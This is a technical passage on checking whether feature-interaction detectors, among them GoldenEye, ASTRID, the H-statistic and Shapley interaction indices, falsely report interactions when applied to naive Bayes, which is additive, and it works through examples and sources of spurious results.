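$e(D_0)$ is the error on the original data, $e(D_i)$ is the error on the $i$-th shuffled version, and $\#$ is the number of shuffled versions on which the classifier did at least as well as on the original. A small p-value means that the classifier rarely did as well once shuffling had removed the links between attributes. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the original data as one of the arrangements, so with 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001.

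For naive Bayes, the p-value can be close to 0 or close to 1. Retraining on the shuffled data produces the same classifier each time, but shuffling also changes the rows it classifies, so its error can rise or fall.

Shuffling lowers the error in the earlier example with a prior of 0.2, where the second attribute is an exact copy of the first. Naive Bayes predicts class 1 only for (1,1). In the original data, that combination occurs in 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0, so the classifier errs in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 20% of cases. Shuffling turns the copy into independent evidence. The combination (1,1) then occurs in 64% of class 1 and 4% of class 0, and the error falls to 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 10.4%.

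The classifier is the same in both calculations, but the shuffled rows are easier for it to classify. They satisfy the independence assumption, so each attribute contributes the evidence that naive Bayes assigns to it.

The six-row example gives the opposite result. Suppose a dataset contains many copies of each row. Naive Bayes makes no errors on the original data. After shuffling, each attribute of a class 1 row equals 1 with probability 2/3, independently of the others, and the probability that at least two of them equal 1 is

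$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 + 3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{20}{27}$$

Class 0 has the same error rate by symmetry, so the overall error rises from 0 to 7/27, or about 26%, and the p-value would be as small as the number of shuffles allows. Shuffling turns some rows of class 1 into 001 or 000. Naive Bayes assigns these rows to class 0, as it would have before the shuffle, but they are still labeled class 1.

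The same could happen on balance-scale, one of the datasets that Henelius and colleagues used, because its labels follow from a fixed rule. Each row describes a scale with a weight from 1 to 5 at a distance from 1 to 5 on each side, and the class is the direction in which the scale tips. Among the rows that tip left, some have a left weight of 1, some a left distance of 1, some a right weight of 5 and some a right distance of 5. Shuffling can bring all four values together in one row. The scale would then tip heavily to the right, but the label would still be "left", so if naive Bayes sensibly predicted "right", its answer would be counted as an error.

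Shuffling the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test rows also adds a smaller source of variation, because values can move between the two. The training counts then differ slightly from one shuffle to the next, so even the retrained naive Bayes classifier is not exactly the same each time.

A significant result in the six-row example would correctly indicate that the attributes depend on each other within classes, but it would be misleading about the classifier. According to Ojala and Garriga, Test 2 "clearly reveals" whether a classifier exploits the dependencies between attributes. Naive Bayes never does, yet a significant result here would suggest that it does. Measuring how often the test detects classifiers that do exploit dependencies requires positive controls.

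### GoldenEye

Test 2 gives one result for all the attributes together and does not identify which ones interact. Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues (2014) introduced GoldenEye in *A Peek into the Black Box* to find the groups of attributes that interact. It uses the same kind of shuffling but moves the columns of a group together, which preserves links within groups and breaks links between them. In the six-row example, the grouping {1,2},{3} keeps the first two values of every row together and pairs them with a third value from any row of the same class.

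GoldenEye examines an already trained classifier without retraining it. It shuffles the rows, passes them to the classifier and calculates fidelity, the share of predictions that match the predictions for the original rows. Fidelity does not depend on whether the predictions are right, so a classifier that makes the same mistakes before and after the shuffling scores 1.

To find groups, GoldenEye first measures a baseline, the fidelity when every attribute forms its own group. It then puts all the attributes into one group and detaches them one at a time, always choosing the attribute whose removal lowers fidelity the least. When fidelity drops below the baseline, it has found a group, which it stores before starting over from the current grouping. Finally, it tests which single attributes it can drop.

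The majority vote shows what goes wrong when naive Bayes is the classifier. Naive Bayes classifies every row correctly here, so shuffling within true classes is the same as shuffling within predicted classes. If a classifier makes errors, shuffling within true classes can swap rows that received different predictions, which lowers fidelity even when the rows are kept intact and no link is broken. With all three columns shuffled separately, the expected fidelity is the 20/27 calculated above, or 0.741.

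With the first two columns kept together, a row of class 1 begins with 11, 10 or 01, and its last value is 0, 1 or 1. These nine combinations are equally likely:

| First two values | Last value 0 | Last value 1 | Last value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | class 1 | class 1 | class 1 |
| 10 | class 0 | class 1 | class 1 |
| 01 | class 0 | class 1 | class 1 |

The prediction is still class 1 in seven of the nine, so fidelity is 7/9 (0.778). Keeping two attributes together preserves more predictions than separating them, so the grouping looks useful even though the log-odds are a plain sum in which every attribute has the same weight.

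GoldenEye would probably report a group because of this difference. Detaching one attribute lowers fidelity from 1 to 0.778, and detaching another lowers it to 0.741, which is the baseline. When a search gets down to a first pair, splitting that pair always brings fidelity to the baseline, even for a genuine pair such as XOR, because every attribute is then on its own. A version of GoldenEye that can find a lone pair must therefore report one when fidelity falls to the baseline, so it would also report a pair for the majority vote. Chance would decide which pair, because the three attributes are interchangeable.

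A larger drop in fidelity does not reliably indicate a real interaction either, because fidelity for naive Bayes falls as the number of attributes grows. With five attributes, let class 1 consist of all rows with exactly three 1s and class 0 of all rows with exactly two. Naive Bayes again predicts by majority, and fidelity with all columns separate is 0.683, down from 0.741. In the same construction with 101 attributes, it is about 0.54, close to the 0.5 that results from separating the two attributes of a classifier that computes XOR.

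The problem also occurs when the data satisfy the independence assumption. In the running example with a prior of 0.2, the attributes are conditionally independent and naive Bayes predicts class 1 only for (1,1). When GoldenEye shuffles within the predicted classes, the rows in class 1 don't change because they are all (1,1). The rows in class 0 include (1,0) and (0,1), and shuffling sometimes combines the two 1s. About 3.6% of the rows in this class become (1,1), which changes their predicted class. Overall fidelity is 0.970 when the attributes are shuffled separately and 1 when they are shuffled together.

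GoldenEye's results for these cases are in a sense correct, because it examines predicted labels, and the labels of naive Bayes are not additive. In the majority vote, the label is the logical OR of the first two attributes when the third is 1, and their logical AND when the third is 0. For predicted labels, the correct expected result is the fidelity given by the naive Bayes formula, such as 0.741 and 0.778 here, rather than an absence of groups. Comparing the output with these values can confirm that the software works, but it does not provide a case in which the method should find nothing.

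GoldenEye has its own advantage: it describes the particular classifier somebody intends to use. Henelius et al. (2016) point out that it reveals the structure of a classifier's function, including structure that comes only from overlearning. Suppose a random forest has picked up a chance combination of age and blood pressure from a small sample. The combination still affects the forest's predictions, so shuffling can lower fidelity and expose it.

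### ASTRID

ASTRID uses GoldenEye's shuffling but tests instead whether a classifier can learn equally well from data in which the links between groups of attributes are broken. It shuffles only the training rows, trains a new classifier on them and measures its accuracy on the unchanged test rows.

For a given grouping $S$, the null hypothesis is that the attributes in different groups are independent within each class. If this is true, all the datasets that the shuffling can produce are as probable as the original one, and the original should not stand out among them. Henelius and colleagues measure how far it does with

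$$p_S = \frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{R} I\left[T(D_i^S) \ge T(D_0)\right]}{1 + R}$$

where $T(D)$ is the test accuracy of a classifier trained on $D$, $D_0$ is the original training data, $D_i^S$ is the $i$-th shuffled version, and $I$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They used $R = 250$ shuffles. If 94 of the 250 retrained classifiers match or beat the original, the p-value is 95/251 = 0.378. If none does, it is 1/251 = 0.004.

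That formula evaluates one grouping at a time, and the number of possible groupings grows very fast, from 15 for four attributes to 115,975 for ten. ASTRID therefore uses a greedy search, scoring each grouping by its average accuracy over 100 shuffles. The search first orders the attributes. It starts with all of them in one group, detaches the one whose separation leaves the accuracy highest, and repeats this until none remains.

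The search then measures the accuracy of splitting the ordered list in two at each possible point. To make $k$ groups, it cuts at the $k-1$ points with the highest accuracy. Suppose the order is 4, 3, 2, 1 and attributes 1 and 2 interact. Cutting after 4 or after 3 keeps the interacting pair together, while cutting after 2 separates it. The best two cuts therefore give the groups {4}, {3} and {1,2}. For ten attributes, the whole procedure evaluates at most 64 groupings. ASTRID then computes a p-value for the best grouping for each number of groups. Among the groupings with a p-value of at least 0.05, it selects the one with the most groups.

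Henelius and colleagues prove that the search finds the best grouping if accuracy always falls when a true group is broken up. They acknowledge that real accuracies do not strictly satisfy this condition, but found that it seemed to hold well in practice. The search still takes a lot of computation, because every score requires training 100 new classifiers. On a chess dataset with 36 attributes, their unoptimised code took 222 minutes for a support vector machine (SVM).

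The test of ASTRID used an artificial dataset of 1,000 rows, with 500 in each class. Attributes 1 and 2 are informative only together, attribute 3 is somewhat informative on its own, and attribute 4 is random noise. The correct grouping is {1,2},{3},{4}. Half of the rows were used for training, a quarter for the search and a quarter for the p-values.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, three groups | Accuracy, all four separate | p-value, all four separate |
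|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.904 | 0.899 | 0.738 | 0.004 |
| Random forest | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.720 | 0.004 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 1.000 |

For the SVM and the random forest, the three groups are correct, and accuracy barely changes until ASTRID splits the pair, when it drops by 16 and 18.5 percentage points respectively. None of the 250 shuffled datasets produced a classifier as good as the original, so the p-value is the smallest possible with 250 shuffles. Both classifiers end up slightly less accurate than naive Bayes. This is plausible because fully shuffled training data satisfy the independence assumption, so a flexible classifier gains nothing from its flexibility.

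Naive Bayes had an accuracy of 0.756 before shuffling and after every shuffle, as the invariance proof implies. The test rows never changed and retraining always produced the same classifier, so it got the same 189 of 250 rows right each time. Because every shuffled accuracy equals the original, every term of the sum is 1 and the p-value is 251/251 = 1.

The ties also made the search detach attributes in numerical order, so at three groups it kept attributes 3 and 4 together, even though attribute 4 is noise. That pair doesn't indicate an interaction, because ASTRID's result is only its final selection, which for naive Bayes was the grouping with all four attributes separate.

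In their 2017 version, Henelius and colleagues replaced the p-value with an interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the shuffled accuracies. They accept a grouping if the upper end is at least as high as the original accuracy. This is almost the same as a p-value cutoff of 0.05, since it requires roughly one shuffled classifier in twenty to reach the original accuracy. For naive Bayes, the interval shrinks to a single number, the original accuracy, so every grouping passes.

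For other classifiers, the groupings can vary. On the 36-attribute chess data, the random forest's selected grouping had 12 groups in the 2016 paper and 16 in the 2017 paper. On the segment dataset, the SVM's had four groups in one paper and three in the other. According to both papers, ASTRID relies on random shuffles and its groupings are not necessarily unique. Naive Bayes avoids this instability, so a single departure from its original accuracy reveals a fault in the procedure.

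Test 2 has the same null hypothesis as ASTRID's test with every attribute in its own group, but the two treat the test rows differently. Henelius and colleagues describe them as equivalent in the 2016 paper, yet they can give different p-values. With many copies of the six rows, naive Bayes would get the smallest possible p-value in Test 2, while its p-value under ASTRID's design has to be 1.

### Which designs make the control exact

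The six-row example, with all attributes separate and many copies of each row, shows the effect of each design on naive Bayes:

| Procedure | Rows it shuffles | Retrains the classifier | Measure | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | Training and test rows | Yes | Error on the shuffled rows | Rises from 0 to 0.259 |
| GoldenEye | Rows passed to the trained classifier | No | Fidelity | Falls from 1 to 0.741 |
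| ASTRID | Training rows only | Yes | Accuracy on untouched test rows | Stays at 1 |

ASTRID's design makes the control exact if the whole training procedure depends only on the values of each attribute within each class. Rescaling a column or dividing it into intervals meets this condition, because shuffling does not change which values the column contains. Replacing the attributes with combinations of correlated columns before training violates it, because shuffling changes the correlations. Choosing attributes or settings by cross-validation within the training rows can also violate it, because shuffling moves values between folds.

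Shuffling can change naive Bayes if the data have missing values and the software deletes incomplete rows before training. Suppose the rows of one class are (1,?), (?,1) and (0,0), where ? marks a missing value. Only (0,0) remains after deletion, so neither attribute ever equals 1. After a shuffle the rows might be (1,1), (?,?) and (0,0). Two complete rows now remain, and each attribute equals 1 in half of them. An analyst who overlooks the missing values might blame the detector for the change. Henelius and colleagues avoided this problem by removing incomplete rows from their real datasets at the outset.

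How ties are counted matters even more. ASTRID's formula counts shuffled classifiers that do at least as well as the original. If a programmer wrote "better than" by mistake, none of the 250 shuffles would be counted for naive Bayes, because they all tie with the original, and the p-value would change from 1 to 0.004. That is the lowest p-value that 250 shuffles can give, so the test would show strong evidence of an interaction for a classifier that cannot use one. Exact ties are less common with an SVM, so the same mistake could go unnoticed.

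Other additive classifiers do not have this invariance. In the earlier example of two correlated Gaussian attributes, shuffling the training rows removes the correlation that logistic regression uses. With enough data, its error on unshuffled test rows rises from 4.8% to 15.9%. ASTRID would correctly report the pair. Smart Bayes can also change, because it learns the weights for its terms from all the attributes together.

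ASTRID gains its exactness by training hundreds of new classifiers instead of examining one finished classifier. It therefore measures what the learning algorithm can gain from links in the data. If a forest has overfitted to a chance combination, that combination doesn't help it classify new rows, so ASTRID is unlikely to report it. But the combination may matter a great deal to an analyst who has to explain a forest already in use at a hospital.

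An exact control is also possible for a fixed classifier, if the measure is the average log-odds within each class instead of fidelity. Let $\pi_k$ be the permutation that the shuffling applies to column $k$. For an additive model, the total over the rows of a class is

$$\sum_i \sum_k t_k\left(x_{\pi_k(i),k}\right) = \sum_k \sum_i t_k\left(x_{i,k}\right)$$

because each column contributes the same values in a different order. (The prior term is the same for every row, so it can't change the comparison.) In the six-row example, the class 1 rows 110, 101 and 011 each have log-odds of 0.693, for a total of 2.079. After the shuffle into 111, 110 and 001, the log-odds are 2.079, 0.693 and −0.693, and the total is again 2.079. Two rows have changed their log-odds, and one of them its predicted class, but the average is the same.

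This measure can detect XOR. If a classifier gives log-odds of 2 to the rows 10 and 01 and −2 to 00 and 11, the average for class 1 falls from 2 to 0 when the columns are shuffled separately. But the measure tests for non-additivity, so shuffling doesn't change the average for logistic regression, even where that model depends on a correlation. It also misses interactions between attributes that are independent within each class. Even if the log-odds contain the product $x_1x_2$, shuffling such attributes doesn't change the distribution of the rows, so the average changes only by chance. To find such an interaction, a method has to compare the classifier's outputs for chosen combinations of attribute values.

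## Running the control on methods that probe a trained model

Many detectors query a trained model instead of retraining it. They set some attributes to chosen values, fill in the others and compare the outputs. The log-odds of naive Bayes are a known sum, $t_0 + \sum_k t_k(x_k)$, so an analyst can work out the correct result of each method before running it. That result is 0 for most methods, but about −1 for some Shapley methods on the running example. Small errors in the software can also make an interaction appear where the correct result is 0.

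### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built the H-statistic from partial dependence. This is a model's average output when some attributes stay at chosen values and the rest vary as they do in the data. For a set of attributes $s$ and $N$ rows,

$$F_s(x_s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_s, x_{i,\setminus s})$$

where $x_{i,\setminus s}$ stands for row $i$'s values on all the other attributes. After shifting every partial dependence function to have mean zero, the statistic for attributes $j$ and $k$ is

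$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

The numerator measures what remains of the pair's joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects, and the denominator measures the whole joint effect. For an additive model, $F_{jk}$ is $t_j + t_k$ minus their means and $F_j$ is $t_j$ minus its mean, so the numerator is zero.

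In the running example with a prior of 0.2, the average log-odds are −2.384. Fixing the first attribute at 1 raises the average to −0.499, so the centred value is 1.885. Fixing it at 0 gives a centred value of −0.887. The last column shows what would remain if the detector used probabilities instead of log-odds.

| Attributes | Joint effect, log-odds | Sum of separate effects | Remainder | Remainder, probabilities |
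|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 3.771 | 3.771 | 0 | 0.168 |
| (1,0) or (0,1) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0 | −0.114 |
| (0,0) | −1.774 | −1.774 | 0 | 0.019 |

$H^2$ is therefore 0 on log-odds and 0.118 on probabilities. If the software uses the same rows for every average, the log-odds terms cancel for any number of rows, apart from rounding.

### Differences and derivatives

Archipelago uses the four-corner comparison described earlier. It compares the case under explanation, $x^*$, with a baseline case $x'$, such as one with every attribute at 0. With the other attributes fixed at values $c$, the score of a pair is

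$$\omega_{ij}(c) = \left(\frac{f(x_i^*,x_j^*,c) - f(x_i^*,x_j',c) - f(x_i',x_j^*,c) + f(x_i',x_j',c)}{h_i h_j}\right)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the distance between $x_i^*$ and $x_i'$. Archipelago computes the score twice, taking $c$ once from the case and once from the baseline, and averages the two. The numerator is the mixed difference, so the score is 0 for naive Bayes log-odds whatever the baseline. No sampling is involved.

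Integrated Hessians replaces the difference with a derivative. It follows the model's mixed second derivative along the path from the baseline to the case:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i^*-x_i')(x_j^*-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\left(x' + \alpha\beta(x^*-x')\right)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

In a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, each term may curve, but its slope never depends on another attribute. The mixed derivative is 0 everywhere, and so is the integral. If the log-odds contained the product $0.667\,x_1x_2$ from the earlier Gaussian example, the method would return a quarter of it, $0.167\,x_1x_2$, for a baseline of 0. (The method counts the pair in both orders and credits the other half of the product to the single attributes.)

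A zero from Integrated Hessians is weak evidence that a model has no interactions when the software has divided continuous attributes into intervals. Each term is then a step function, whose derivative is 0 except at the jumps. A model with a real interaction between two step functions also has a mixed derivative of 0 almost everywhere, so the method would miss the interaction. Archipelago does not have this problem as long as the corners at which it evaluates the model lie in the intervals where the interaction occurs.

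Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, look for interactions in a third way. They divide one attribute into intervals and calculate, for each row in an interval, how much the model's output changes between the interval's two ends. They then predict these changes with a sum of smooth curves, one for each of the other attributes. If an attribute helps to predict the changes, it interacts with the first. For naive Bayes, every row in an interval gives the same change, so the other attributes can't help to predict it. In their simulations, the method worked well for pairwise interactions but had trouble with strong correlations and with interactions among three or more attributes.

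### Shapley interaction indices

Shapley methods treat attributes as players in a cooperative game. The value $v(T)$ is the model's average output when the detector knows only the attributes in $T$. Their basic quantity is the discrete derivative, which applies the four-corner comparison to sets of known attributes:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

With more than two attributes, this value can depend on which others the detector already knows, so each index averages over the possible sets $T$. For $n$ attributes, the Shapley interaction index is

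$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{\Delta_{ij}(T)}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|T|}}$$

According to Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, it equals the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present minus its Shapley value when $j$ is absent. Their own index, for pairs, uses different weights:

$$I_{ij}^{\text{Taylor}} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T} \frac{\Delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

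With three attributes, the first formula gives equal weight to the pair's effect with and without the third attribute. The second gives two thirds of the weight to the effect without it.

Faith-Shap works by regression. It looks for a constant, one number per attribute and one per pair whose sums come as close as possible to $v(T)$ for every set $T$. As Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, write it, a set of size $t$ has weight $1/\binom{n-2}{t-1}$ in the squared error, while the empty and full sets have such large weights that the sums must match them exactly. (The paper describes the Python library shapiq, which computes all these indices.)

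If $v$ is additive, every $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ is 0, so both averages are 0 whatever their weights. Faith-Shap also gives 0, because the single-attribute numbers already fit $v$ perfectly. With only two attributes, the three indices always agree, since $T$ can only be empty.

The SHAP library's interaction values need to be doubled before they are compared with shapiq's. As *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024) explains, SHAP splits a pair's effect equally between the entries $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ of a matrix, and an attribute's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interactions. An entry of −0.499 in that matrix therefore describes the same interaction as a value of −0.998 in shapiq.

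### Filling in absent attributes

An additive model does not guarantee an additive $v$. A trained classifier needs a value for every attribute, so the detector has to fill in the attributes treated as unknown. Baseline filling uses fixed values. Marginal filling draws the missing values from their overall distribution, ignoring the known attributes. Conditional filling draws them from cases that share the known values.

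For an additive model, baseline and marginal filling give

$$v(S) = t_0 + \sum_{k\in S} t_k(x_k) + \sum_{k\notin S} m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the term's value at the baseline or its overall average. Since $m_k$ doesn't change when the detector learns another attribute, $v$ is a sum over attributes. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) derives the same result for groups of attributes, provided that they are independent or the filling ignores the dependence.

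Under conditional filling, learning one attribute also changes the expected terms of the others. With two attributes, the interaction becomes

$$\Delta_{12} = -\big(E[t_2 \mid x_1] - E[t_2]\big) - \big(E[t_1 \mid x_2] - E[t_1]\big)$$

In the running example, each term averages −0.499 overall and 0 when the other attribute is known to be 1. Each bracket is therefore 0.499, which gives the −0.998 found earlier for (1,1). The table also includes the filling method that TreeSHAP uses for decision trees.

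| Known attributes | Marginal | Conditional | Tree weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.384 | −2.384 | −2.384 |
| First = 1 | −0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| Second = 1 | −0.499 | 0 | −0.499 |
| Both = 1 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.998 | −0.499 |

*Beyond TreeSHAP*, by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, describes the tree method, which follows both branches when a tree splits on an unknown attribute and weights each by its share of the training rows. The last column assumes a tree that reproduces the log-odds exactly, splitting first on attribute 1 and then on attribute 2. When attribute 1 is known, the method follows one branch, and the weights for attribute 2 come only from the training rows in that branch. Knowing attribute 2 doesn't change the weights at the first split. The result is half conditional and half marginal, so even a perfect tree copy of naive Bayes gets −0.499.

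Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give a general formula for linear functions of two normally distributed attributes. The interaction is 0 under baseline and marginal filling. Under conditional filling it is

$$-\frac{\beta_2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}(x_1-\mu_1) - \frac{\beta_1\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_2^2}(x_2-\mu_2)$$

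where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the slopes, $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are each attribute's mean and variance. The formula also works for two binary attributes. In the running example the slopes are 2.773, the covariance is 0.0576, the variances are 0.2176 and each attribute is 0.68 above its mean, which again gives −0.998.

Conditional filling can even produce an interaction with an attribute the classifier ignores. In the earlier example with two correlated Gaussian attributes, naive Bayes has log-odds of $2x_1$ and gives $x_2$ no weight. But the average of $x_1$ is $0.8x_2$ when only $x_2$ is known, so the interaction is $-1.6x_2$.

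Muschalik and colleagues interpret a negative discrete derivative as redundancy and a positive one as synergy, but the sign also depends on the direction in which the attributes push the log-odds. At (0,0) in the running example, conditional filling gives +0.470, although the attributes overlap there just as they do at (1,1). Both attributes push the log-odds down at (0,0), so correcting for the overlap raises the log-odds. Explaining class 0 instead of class 1 would reverse every sign without changing the classifier.

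### Which filling to use

The dispute over filling is partly about what an explanation is for. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional filling confuses association with causation, and they recommend interventional filling (here the same as marginal filling) for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional filling in risk management. They object that interventional filling tests the model on combinations that never occur and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated attributes.

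*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$. Marginal filling always gives $x_2$ a score of 0, while conditional filling gives it credit if it is correlated with $x_1$. That credit makes sense as a measure of what information the prediction reflects, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the model computes.

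In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) find serious problems with both conditional and interventional filling. Conditional filling requires a second model of how the attributes are related, while interventional filling takes the model being explained outside the data it learned from. The second problem produced wrong results in an experiment in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), which tests GADGET, a method that divides the data where an attribute's effect changes. For a neural network and two attributes with a correlation of 0.9, a version of GADGET based on partial dependence chose the wrong attribute for its first split in 9 of 30 runs. A version that stayed close to the observed data always chose correctly. At correlations of 0.7 or below, both versions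 always chose correctly.

Marginal filling remains the natural choice for the naive Bayes control because its correct answer is 0. Unusual combinations of feature values cause no trouble, since naive Bayes applies the same sum to them as to any other case. For the same reason, the control cannot show how a neural network's erratic behaviour on such combinations would affect the detector.

Someone who plans to use conditional filling on the target model should still run the control with conditional filling, and compare the result with −0.998 instead of 0. This is a demanding test, because the software has to estimate the conditional distribution. Muschalik and colleagues call that estimation challenging, and they cite a comparison of several methods in which none was clearly best. If the data satisfy the naive Bayes assumption, the classifier supplies the correct distribution itself:

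$$P(x_2 \mid x_1) = \sum_y P(x_2 \mid y)\,P(y \mid x_1)$$

For other data, the analyst can simulate rows from a known distribution and calculate the answer from that.

### Where false reports come from

Sampling is one source of error. With marginal filling, a naive Bayes pair scores exactly 0 if the detector uses the same background rows for every set of known attributes. If it draws new rows for each set, the averages no longer cancel, and the score in the running example has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{7.58/m}$ for $m$ rows. That is 0.275 with 100 rows, the sample size in one of shapiq's code examples, and 0.122 with 512, the number of background rows Fumagalli and colleagues used. With 100 new rows per set, a score of 0.3 would therefore be unremarkable.

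With many attributes, a detector can't evaluate every set, so it has to sample sets as well. Some estimators average discrete derivatives, which are all 0 for an additive $v$, so these estimators return 0 however few sets they sample. Others average the values $v(T)$ with positive and negative weights and reach 0 only after many samples. The shapiq library contains both kinds, so an analyst should run the control with the estimator intended for the target model.

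The H-statistic has a different weakness. If two attributes hardly affect the output, its denominator is close to 0, and a tiny error in the numerator can produce a large ratio. Suppose an error with a standard deviation of 0.01 enters the joint effect of a pair. In the running example, the joint effect has a standard deviation of 2.06, so $H$ is about 0.005. For a weak pair whose estimated joint effect has a standard deviation of 0.02, the same error gives $H = 0.5$. In the extreme case, naive Bayes trained on XOR data, all the terms are 0, so $H$ is 0 divided by 0 and the reported value depends on how the software handles that.

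The H-statistic has indicated spurious interactions in published studies. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, fitted boosted trees to simulated data in which attributes 1 and 2 interact. The pairs (8,9) and (7,10) had the highest H-statistics, although none of those four attributes affects the outcome. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, found many strong but spurious interactions among five noise attributes in a random forest. Most disappeared when they left out the H-statistic's denominator.

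Friedman and Popescu had already suggested another remedy, dividing by the variation of the whole model's output. The result reflects how much an interaction matters to the model overall, so weak pairs can no longer dominate the ranking. *REPID* (2022) proves that, even without numerical error, the pair with the highest $H$ need not have the strongest interaction, because the original denominator includes the attributes' separate effects.

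Some detectors fit a simpler surrogate to the trained model and look for interactions in the surrogate, which can contain interactions the original lacks. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which fits boosted trees to the values of sampled coalitions, attributes the surrogate's error to the kind of function it can represent and to variation in the sample. Both can matter for naive Bayes. Under marginal filling in the running example, $v$ is −2.384 with neither attribute known, −0.499 with one and 1.386 with both. A small tree might split on whether the first attribute is known, and then on the second only if it is. Its three predictions would be −1.442, −0.499 and 1.386, giving a mixed difference of 1.386 + 0.499 + 1.442 − 1.442 = 1.885. All of this comes from the missing split on the second attribute, which would add a fourth leaf and bring the difference to 0.

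*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) shows that two attributes can interact in a tree only if they occur on the same path from root to leaf. Sharing a path doesn't guarantee an interaction, as the four-leaf tree shows. A surrogate made only of one-split trees will pass the naive Bayes control automatically, but it can't represent interactions in any other model either.

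Surrogates trained on real rows can also go wrong when attributes are correlated. If the second attribute is an exact copy of the first, the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), where naive Bayes gives −4.159 and 1.386. The correct sum, $-4.159 + 2.773x_1 + 2.773x_2$, fits these values perfectly, but so does $-4.159 + 5.545x_1x_2$, which is pure interaction, so no measure of fit on those rows can distinguish them.

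Clipped probabilities cause false reports when a detector converts them back to log-odds. Software may clip probabilities to between, say, 0.0000001 and 0.9999999 to avoid infinite values, which limits the log-odds to ±16.118. If the running example has 14 attributes, all equal to 1, the true log-odds are 18.022. They fall to 15.249 when one attribute changes to 0 and to 12.477 when two do. The true mixed difference is 0, but clipping 18.022 to 16.118 changes it to 16.118 − 15.249 − 15.249 + 12.477 = −1.904 (calculated from unrounded values). Taking the log-odds directly from the classifier avoids the error.

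Grids and intervals can create similar errors. To save time, software may calculate the joint partial dependence on a coarser grid than the separate ones and draw straight lines between the points. The curved term $-0.693 + 0.375x^2$ from the earlier Gaussian example is −0.318 at $x = 1$, but a straight line between its values at 0 and 2 gives 0.057. If only the joint function uses this line, the difference of 0.375 becomes part of the remainder used to calculate H and is counted as interaction. Using the same grid for all the functions removes this error.

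Intervals raise a similar problem for methods based on slopes. Between 0 and 1, the slope of the same term rises from 0 to 0.75. If a detector used the slope at each row's own value, a second attribute that tended to rise with the first would appear to change the first's effect. Heiß and colleagues avoid this by measuring every row's change between the same two endpoints.

Rounding matters most when a method divides by a small number. Suppose a model returns log-odds with about seven significant digits, and two attributes each differ from the baseline by only 0.001. An error of 0.0000002 in Archipelago's numerator becomes 0.2 after division by $h_ih_j$. The significance test in SAILS could have a similar problem on naive Bayes. It compares explained with unexplained variation, and both are close to 0 because the changes within an interval differ only by rounding error. A small p-value would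 not be evidence of an interaction unless the changes also varied by a meaningful amount.

### Published tests on additive effects

Friedman and Popescu tested the H-statistic on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 attributes. Attributes 1 to 3 interacted with each other, as did 4 and 5. Attribute 6 had a strongly curved effect of its own, attributes 7 and 8 had linear effects, and the other 92 had none. After correcting for the values expected by chance, they found interactions for the first five attributes and no evidence of any for attributes 6 to 10. Attribute 6 is the most informative negative case, because a poor detector could easily report its curve as an interaction.

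Inglis and colleagues had a less reassuring result when they made attributes 4 and 5 strongly correlated (about 0.92). Even without the denominator, the statistic showed a moderate interaction between the two, which the researchers call spurious and attribute to bias in the partial dependence estimates. But their model was a random forest, which may have learned to combine the correlated attributes even though the data did not require it. Friedman and Popescu warn that even an accurate model can contain such interactions. Naive Bayes can help separate the two explanations. Its H-statistic should be 0 at any correlation, so a positive value would suggest that the detector's calculations produced the interaction, while a 0 would make the forest the more likely source.

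The shapiq library comes with a much larger set of tests, 100 benchmark games in 2,042 configurations. The models listed for these games include decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, nearest-neighbour models, linear and logistic regression, and neural networks, but not naive Bayes. The benchmark measures how closely fast estimators match exact Shapley values for the same game. One of its measures, the share of the five strongest interactions that an estimator finds, would be meaningless for naive Bayes under marginal filling because every pair ties at 0, but mean squared error would still work.

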